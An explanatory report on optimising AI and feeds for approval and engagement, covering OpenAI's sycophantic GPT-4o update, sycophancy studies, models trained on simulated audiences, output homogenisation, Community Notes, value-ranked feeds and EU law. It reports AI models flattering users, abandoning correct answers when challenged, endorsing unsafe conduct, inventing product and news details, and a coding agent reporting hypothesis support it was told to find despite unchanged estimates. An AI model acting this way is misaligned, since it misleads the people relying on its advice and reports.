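Approval and benefit mostly coincide when people can check an answer on the spot, as with a recipe conversion. They diverge when the consequences arrive later. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw may give its praise a thumbs-up and discover the flaw a year later, too late for the rating to reflect it.

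### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model had become more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

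OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

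An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.8 lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores 0.37 higher overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

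The update had been through several checks before its release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI launched the update because users in a trial responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people like flattery enough to distort the training, they will probably like it in a trial too.

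OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first report, it had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be an improvement, but much depends on how the company measures satisfaction, since people can return to a chatbot for years because it agrees with them.

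These reports are unusually frank, though they contain only OpenAI's early assessment. The company didn't publish a test that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. It's encouraging that OpenAI reversed the update quickly, especially compared with Facebook's slow revision of its emoji weights. But this flattery was blatant enough for people to notice within days, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

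### Measuring flattery since then

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in three ways. The first is how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when challenged. The second is how often it echoes a user's opinion on subjects such as politics and philosophy. The third is whether its responses go too far in protecting the user's self-image.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If a model is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and changes 46% of its answers whether or not they are right, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46, or about 52%, barely better than chance.

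Flattering users about their own conduct may matter more than agreeing with them about facts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when the behaviour is unsafe or unethical. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research as evidence that sycophantic advice can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The user may well rate such advice highly, but the other person in the conflict has no way to rate it.

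The scores depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that results change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that studies often use automated judges that nobody has checked against human perceptions of flattery. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The same paper credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing changed answers to training that rewards agreeableness, but *Don't Blame The Preferences*, as its title suggests, questions whether preference data are at fault.

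### Training models to win an audience

An advertiser or campaign could train a model on whatever text wins customers or votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were told to stay truthful and wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

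For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o mini with different biographies, commented on them and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages on the one most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives results for that variant on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged a message to misrepresent a product or contain disinformation.

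| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six rows. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised a bombing's death toll from the reported "at least 78" to 80.

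The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the Qwen model's increase from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase is large and stayed much the same when El and Zou repeated the check. The sales result for Llama is much weaker. The rise from 2.3% to 2.6% is about three extra pitches, and repeat checks of the untrained model's pitches varied by more than that, from 1.8% to 2.5%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

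El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased on average. Election disinformation showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increase in false content therefore depends partly on the audience, and the experiment can't show which simulated audience is more like a real one.

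In one test, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to its win rate in simulation. That is good evidence that the sales gains carry over to human readers, but these readers never received the product. A real buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in ways their simulated ones couldn't. The simulation is probably most realistic where mistakes are hard to trace, as with a news post that people read once and forget.

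### Whether machine-written content is more alike

Training on approval could also make content more uniform. Suppose 55% of people prefer a metaphor comparing time to a river, 45% prefer one comparing it to a weaver, and a model uses each half the time before this training. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, the trained model will choose the river 88% of the time. Recommenders can concentrate attention on a few popular items, but a model trained this way rarely writes the less popular ones in the first place.

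Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request opening ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike, scoring 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of similarity to the group average. Scores for stories written without AI spanned about 8 points. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, even though readers as a whole got a narrower range of stories.

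Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. (This is a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who simulated feedback loops.) For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

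The team also found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar quality. This fits the river example, in which a single score represents a public that disagrees. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or training on other models' output might explain the sameness, and the finding doesn't show that reward models caused it.

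#### How much of the similarity is real

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Those pairs score only 0.1 to 0.2, and any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison implied.

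A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. That rate may not be unusual, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody had measured how often they do so when asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to measure this, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

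Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more similar to each other than the human stories were. Different companies' models may also be becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) covers three years of models and reports that the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the task was to invent unusual uses for objects. On the requests from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

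#### When the narrowing is small or absent

People's writing loses less variety when they supply the ideas themselves. In a preregistered experiment, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had people write metaphors alone, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. Ideas from AI made the metaphors significantly more alike, while polishing had no measurable effect on their similarity. Polishing did make the explanations accompanying the metaphors more uniform, so it preserved variety in ideas better than variety in style. Readers gave higher ratings to writers who took their ideas from AI, which is the same conflict of incentives that Doshi and Hauser found.

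Rewards can change how people use generative AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials, with 200 and 400 people. Participants with AI wrote more varied product pitches when the researchers paid them for originality instead of quality, mainly because they copied less of the AI's text. The effect on short stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Neither group's writing was as varied as that of people working without AI. The participants with the most experience of AI relied on it more and wrote the most similar texts, so advice to learn the tools better may not make people's writing more varied.

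Some studies find no narrowing. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model a different author biography for each piece of fiction. Average similarity in one genre, prize-nominated fiction, fell from 0.682 to 0.580, and the AI texts were more varied within genres than human-written ones. Dong and Yakura also gave models detailed personas, based on their participants, but every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The length and type of writing may explain the difference, since a biography provides more material for a novel than for a single metaphor.

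Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no narrowing in research methods. They gave two AI agents a dataset that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. OpenAI's Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as the human teams (17.9 compared with 15.9), and Anthropic's Claude Code tried 52.9. Counting models can overstate variety, though, since Codex used the same basic estimation method in 95% of its runs. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, even though the underlying estimates barely changed.

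### Feeds of generated video

AI-generated content is already mixed into ordinary feeds. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a visible rise in AI artwork on image platforms and growing use of AI tools by video creators. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both dedicated feeds of short AI-generated videos.

People still wrote the prompts for most of these videos, so the feeds kept the usual division between creators and a ranking system, but with much cheaper production. A bigger change would come if the system generated videos for each viewer and learned from how long they watched. On YouTube, a creator has to notice that a certain opening keeps people watching, then film another video with a similar opening. A generator could test a hundred openings in an afternoon. It could also adjust every second of a video, whereas a ranker can only accept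 or reject the video as a whole.

Generated content could benefit viewers with unusual interests, such as the jazz fan who keeps getting chart pop, because a video would no longer need a large audience to be worth making. A company that produces its own videos can also train the system to avoid false claims, which it can't do with uploaders. But if the target is watch time, the system is rewarded for increasing moreishness, like the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and has far more ways to do it. This prediction comes from theory and from experiments with text. Testing it would require randomly assigning viewers to generated feeds with different targets and asking them later whether they were glad of the time they spent.

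### Repeating the recommenders' mistake

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that developers of generative AI risk repeating the history of recommendation systems. Designers of those systems moved from optimising for clicks and likes to optimising for "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by retention. Chatbot developers now rely on ratings of single responses, and Denton and colleagues call this neglect of effects over months and years "alignment myopia".

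They list possible costs that a rating given seconds after an answer can't capture. In a year-long study they cite, AI first made cancer specialists faster, then gradually eroded their expertise. A student who gets a finished essay may be delighted with it and learn nothing. They also cite evidence of benefits, including relief from loneliness and better learning from carefully designed tutors, so they don't claim that satisfying people is usually bad for them.

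The comparison with recommenders is strongest for sycophancy, where OpenAI added a signal of immediate approval, saw good results in a small trial and then had to withdraw the update. It is weaker for tasks with checkable answers, because developers reward correctness as well as approval, and programmers quickly find out when their code fails. Denton and colleagues' broader warnings draw on many studies of varying quality, and they acknowledge that training on short-term preferences isn't the only cause of the harms they describe. Loneliness may lead a person to use a chatbot heavily, and that person would perhaps have become lonelier without it.

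The longer-term effects are also hard to turn into a training signal. Following people for a year is expensive, and by the end the company may have replaced the model several times. Even if researchers found that users had become worse at handling disagreement, they would struggle to trace this to particular answers among thousands. Developers would also have to decide how far to override what users ask for. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day might reasonably resent a chatbot trained to build their resilience instead.

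## What happens when the target is changed

A platform that wants to rank by something better than engagement still needs a score for every post it might show, within a second or two. Satisfaction on reflection can't be measured that way, so every alternative starts with another proxy. A platform can survey a few people and predict everyone else's answers, look for approval from people who usually disagree, have a language model rate posts against a list of values, or let users set the ranking weights themselves.

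A chronological feed would avoid the choice, but people use such feeds less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the seven-platform workshop that Milli and colleagues cite. In the 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Firms are therefore more likely to add to engagement ranking than to abandon it.

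### Surveys and quality scores

Other platforms can use surveys much as YouTube uses its star ratings. They can ask about a small random sample of posts ("Is this post worth your time?"), predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score as another weighted term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts.

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters, a classifier or a simple rule can assign it, for instance to mark clickbait or copied material. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Quality scores are meant to correct this problem.

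Predicted survey answers are imprecise. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. A post two standard deviations above average on the prediction would then be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average on the real answers. The wording also matters, because most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once tried to spread answers more widely by offering options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

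Most of the published results come from the companies' own tests, several of them in leaked documents:

| Change to the ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts (2020) | 12% fewer views of misinformation over 15 days |
| Facebook added predicted dislikes, learned partly from people closing posts (2022) | 8–10% less "viral inflammatory content" |
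| Facebook removed some quality scores for a random group | More activity after one month, less after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, then above the comparison group after three months |

In the last two rows, the short-run result was misleading. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that relied on such tests would have dropped Facebook's quality scores and kept the tabloid videos. A firm can therefore keep ranking by engagement even where doing so loses it users, without anyone intending harm.

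The case for surveys is less complete. The claim that they improve retention rests on company reports at the workshop, and those who made it knew of no clear public evidence for it. Changes to ranking typically shift broader outcomes, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 SD. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about six months after introducing "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people with and without the new ranking.

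### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) credits the Community Notes method to Wojcik and colleagues, who designed it for Twitter in 2022, and the broader idea of bridging to Ovadya and Thorburn.

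A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

The software estimates all of these from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing a viewpoint, and the helpfulness term captures the rest. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its position is less than 0.5 from zero, and it meets some other conditions.

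In an invented example, four raters in the left camp have a position of +1 and two in the right camp have a position of −1. General mood and friendliness add up to 0.2 for each rater.

| | Left camp's ratings | Right camp's ratings | Simple average | Helpfulness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Note 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.06 |

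With these positions, helpfulness is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.2. For note 1 that is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30. The two notes have the same simple average, but only note 2 passes. If a hundred more people from the left camp called note 1 helpful, its score would still be 0.30.

The real system also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero until enough ratings arrive. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With only six ratings, note 2 would score 0.49 × 6/(6 + 9), or about 0.20, and it would need roughly 40 similar ratings to reach 0.40. This makes it harder for a handful of friends to get a note published, but it also slows the system. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By the time a note appears, around 80% of the post's engagement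 has usually happened.

Notes work when they appear, but getting them published is difficult. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on Covid vaccines accurate. Of nearly 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other condition, about a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Most such notes stop getting ratings within three days.

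Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published about 36,000 that X didn't. Most of the benefit would come from these extra notes. The rule would also have sped up approval of the notes that both systems publish by a median of 0.9 hours, a small gain against a 26-hour delay.

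Meta initially built its Community Notes on X's code. In September 2025 it said volunteers had written over 15,000 notes and it had published 6% of them, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found corrective notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the US since April 2025, compared with a rate of 20.5% for X's programme. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concluded that notes could improve discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection from manipulation, but could be dangerous in repressive countries and during conflicts.

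Agreement between camps isn't the same as truth. The system would withhold Note 1 even if it were a correct statement about a politician whom the right camp supports, and would pass a false claim that both camps liked. Bridging is also harder to apply to a whole feed, because most posts never receive ratings from both sides. Facebook did find in 2020 that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful and to attract less bullying. In Burton and colleagues' small experiment, bridging did better on accuracy than personalised engagement ranking but worse than plain engagement ranking.

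### Feeds ranked by values the user chooses

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that found almost no overlap between engagement ranking and users' chosen values, got that result from a working feed. They used the language model GPT-4o to rate each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight for that value. Posts with equal scores keep the order X gave them.

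Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about a nurse winning an award might rate 4 for caring and 5 for achievement, and score 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. A post gloating over a company takeover might rate 6 for achievement and 5 for power, and score 3 − 5 = −2. Like the engagement score, this is a weighted sum, but the user sets the weights, and the terms are ratings of the post's content instead of predictions of what the viewer will do.

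Participants compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and guessed which was which. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Weights | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 141 people | One value at a time, taken from a questionnaire | 76.1% |
| 250 people | One value, set with a slider | 72.6% |
| 250 people | Two or more values, set with sliders | 61.5% |

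If everyone who couldn't tell was guessing, people recognised the feed in about 45% of comparisons with one slider and 23% with several. This fits Popowski and colleagues' finding that people can predict a ranking only if it follows a single familiar idea. Recognition also varied between values, from about 90% for caring and for protecting nature to no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others.

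The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders mostly chose weights that matched their own values, and their choices raised the share of posts about caring for others much more than the share about personal success. This reasonably suggests that the controls capture something people care about. But each participant used the system only once, and the experiments measured recognition, not whether people were happier with the feed or would have kept using it.

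Nineteen values may be too few. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) took 145 values from six frameworks in psychology and research on online communities, removed those that a single post can't express, and merged those that often occurred together, leaving 78. Their browser extension takes five to ten seconds to reorder a live X feed.

Ten of the 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single framework. In a later test, 257 people were given either the full library or one framework for ten minutes. Among those with the full library, 31.8% used even the least popular value, while most values appealed to fewer than half. People with the full library also chose more specific values. They gave "equality" an average weight of 0.07, compared with 0.50 among those with a single framework, perhaps because they could choose "tolerance" or "broadminded" instead. Participants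 most consistently wanted more cheerful, useful and imaginative posts, and less spam.

### How many people use controls

Participants in these studies moved sliders because researchers had paid them to try the system. Cunningham and colleagues report that on real platforms, at most a few percent of users use the controls over ranking, apart from following accounts. They cite research from 2022 in which between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed.

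In an internal Meta test, the default setting strongly affected whether people hid the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% hid the numbers when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The people in the second group hadn't necessarily formed a preference, but few in the first group can have made a considered choice either. Putting a control on every post also raises participation, by as much as ten times on one platform.

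A rarely used control can still improve the ranking for everyone, because the platform can learn from the few people who use it. Facebook's dislike model relied on such signals. Heavy users and organised groups supply most of these signals, so platforms often cap how much any one person's reports count.

On Bluesky, tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help users write their own feeds, which others can subscribe to. A feed like this can show its rule openly. The workshop found no strong evidence on whether openness by itself keeps people on a platform, although one company said that explanations such as "person X also clicked this" increased retention. Those explanations may have worked because people like to know what their friends are reading.

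### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest independent comparison of alternative rankings so far. Stray and colleagues ran a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of academic judges, and added two of their own. They reported in March 2026 that trust in other people rose slightly.

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, it sent the first 50 or so posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that any delay affected everyone.

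| Ranking | What it did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept the platform's own ranking | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments whose wording showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes | 1,391 |
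| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | 1,433 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 |

The groups add up to slightly more than the final sample of 9,386, apparently because they include some people who hadn't completed the first survey.

"Bridging" means different things in these rankings. Diverse Approval comes closest to bridging-based ranking, though it used a language model's guess about approval instead of real ratings from both sides. The two Uprank Bridging rankings were based only on a post's wording, so a compassionate post about abortion could rank highly even if half the country rejected it.

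#### Polarization and time spent

The researchers measured affective polarization with feeling thermometers and questions about having friends in each party. In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. "Experience" combines questions about useful, meaningful and upsetting moments on the platforms.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
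|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

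A fall of 0.027 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. All five estimates point the same way, which makes the combined result more believable, but the experiment was too small to show that any one ranking beats another.

The paper's best-known figure is a 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap between people's own party and the other, which Stray and colleagues compare to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. On its own, the result isn't significant at the 5% level, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 degrees to no change. People seem to have become slightly cooler towards their own side as well as warmer towards the other. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1-degree figure covers only warmth towards the other side, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

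The paper's combined figures for time probably describe only two of the five rankings. It reports that the five together raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but its tables give the same figure for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, and the Facebook and Reddit figures match in the same way. A simple average of the five results for X is only 0.13 minutes, whereas for polarization the simple average agrees with the combined result. The individual results still show that a change in ranking can raise time on X, since two of the five rankings clearly did. Diverse Approval clearly lowered it.

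#### What didn't change, and who was left

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Responses to short questions that the extension placed in people's feeds showed no significant effect either, though few people answered them.

Recruiting people and keeping them in the study was difficult. The researchers approached over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 55% kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Fewer than half of those answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, but people willing to keep a research extension for months may not be typical. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

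The data cover about six months, but the new rankings began between early September and late October, depending on the ranking and platform, so people had used them for roughly three to four months by the final survey in January. The extension also did not move adverts or posts without text.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform made such a change itself. The change would reach people's phones as well as their desktops, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what spreads. The argument about phones is strong, but adaptation could increase or reduce the effect, because people who write posts may imitate whatever the classifier rewards. Some team members are building feeds for Bluesky, which should allow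 a test with real users on their phones.

### Who chooses the values

Somebody has to decide which qualities a better feed should have. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers and judges chose to reduce hostility without trying to remove disagreement. Many people would accept that aim, but a platform could use the same software to promote obedience to a government. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is a good reason to let users set the weights.

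Designers still have influence when users choose their own values, because designers pick the list of values, write the definitions and set the starting point. Alexandria shows new users five values first, including "a world at peace" and "collectivism", and suggests others that resemble the ones they pick. Since most people leave settings alone, whoever sets the default chooses the values for most users.

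Surveys look more neutral than they are. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. They cite former Facebook employees who claim the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That might be a sensible way to pick a survey question, but users' answers then helped support a policy Facebook had already chosen.

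### Whether value-matched feeds become one-sided

A feed that gives people what they say they want could show them less of what their political opponents think, as Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed did. Value-ranked feeds carry a similar risk, since Republicans and Democrats tend to hold different values. Someone who lowers the weight on tradition may unintentionally remove most conservatives from their feed.

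Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can push a value up or down, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Neither idea has been tested. Both would partly override the user's choice, so a platform would have to explain why its judgment is better than the user's. The experiments didn't measure the political balance of the feeds people built, which would be easy to add.

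Deliberately changing the political mix has drawbacks too. The two rankings that clearly made people's experience worse, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, brought in posts from sources people hadn't chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reordered existing posts and lowered polarization by about as much as Add News, without making the experience significantly worse. The differences are small enough that chance could explain part of this contrast, but it suggests that a platform should try reordering posts before replacing them.

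### Whether people will game the new measures

Goodhart's law applies to these proxies as much as to engagement. Some fail before anybody tries to exploit them. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped their classifier for it because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used it, writers would have learned to write longer comments. A company can similarly exploit a score for caring by writing a caring post about a flood to sell umbrellas.

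Bridging is harder to cheat, since a note needs support from people who don't normally agree, but it is still possible. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who deliberately mark down helpful notes, and Laprevotte reports that a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes they target. Accounts can also pose as members of the other camp by rating like them for a while, then supply the cross-party approval that a note needs.

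Random surveys are harder to game because nobody can volunteer to answer one. An organised group can report a post a thousand times, but it can't make the platform survey its members about that post. Publishers can still learn what kinds of content the prediction model scores highly, so the platform has to keep collecting new answers and retraining the model. Using several measures would also make gaming harder, though someone has to choose a weight for each one.

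### What firms stand to gain

Companies have some reason to change their targets voluntarily. People used Facebook and YouTube more in the long run when the companies gave weight to quality. In the Bluesky experiment, people whose feed reduced the influence of extreme users enjoyed the site more after the election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge adds evidence that current rankings don't always maximise the time people spend, at least on X.

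There are also reasons to doubt that firms will change their targets much. The benefits may take months to appear, while the people responsible for a launch see two weeks of data. Desktop Facebook use fell under four of the five alternative rankings, by around 0.3 to 0.5 minutes a day from an average of about 5.5 minutes. A company with billions of users would notice a loss of that size. Rating every post with a large language model also costs money, though this matters less each year as prices fall.

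A firm gains most from changes that help its users and keep them coming back, such as removing clickbait, and much less from changes that benefit other people. For example, it earns nothing if a calmer feed makes a user kinder to their neighbours. Laws are most likely to matter for this second kind of change.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes the broadest legal duties on recommendation systems. It applies to most online platforms, with extra rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

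| Duty | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Platforms other than small firms | Explain in plain language the main factors that decide what users see, and any options for changing them |
| Systemic risk | Very large platforms | Assess each year how their design and algorithms could harm, for example, public debate, children or mental health, and reduce those risks |
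| A non-profiled option | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user |

All three duties are in force, but none specifies what a company must maximise. A platform can meet the transparency duty by explaining accurately that it ranks by predicted engagement. The non-profiled option doesn't have to be the default, and the figures on controls suggest few people will look for it. The systemic risk duty has the most potential to change a target, because a regulator can argue that the target itself creates the risk.

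The European Commission, which enforces the Act for the largest platforms, began to make that argument on 6 February 2026, when it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission objected that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok, which could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

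In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted Meta to disable both features or risk a fine of up to $12 billion. MediaPost's *EU Commission: Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) also lists notifications and personalised recommendations among the features at issue. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, autoplay and infinite scroll make it harder for the reflective self to leave, so removing them could help users even if the ranking stayed the same.

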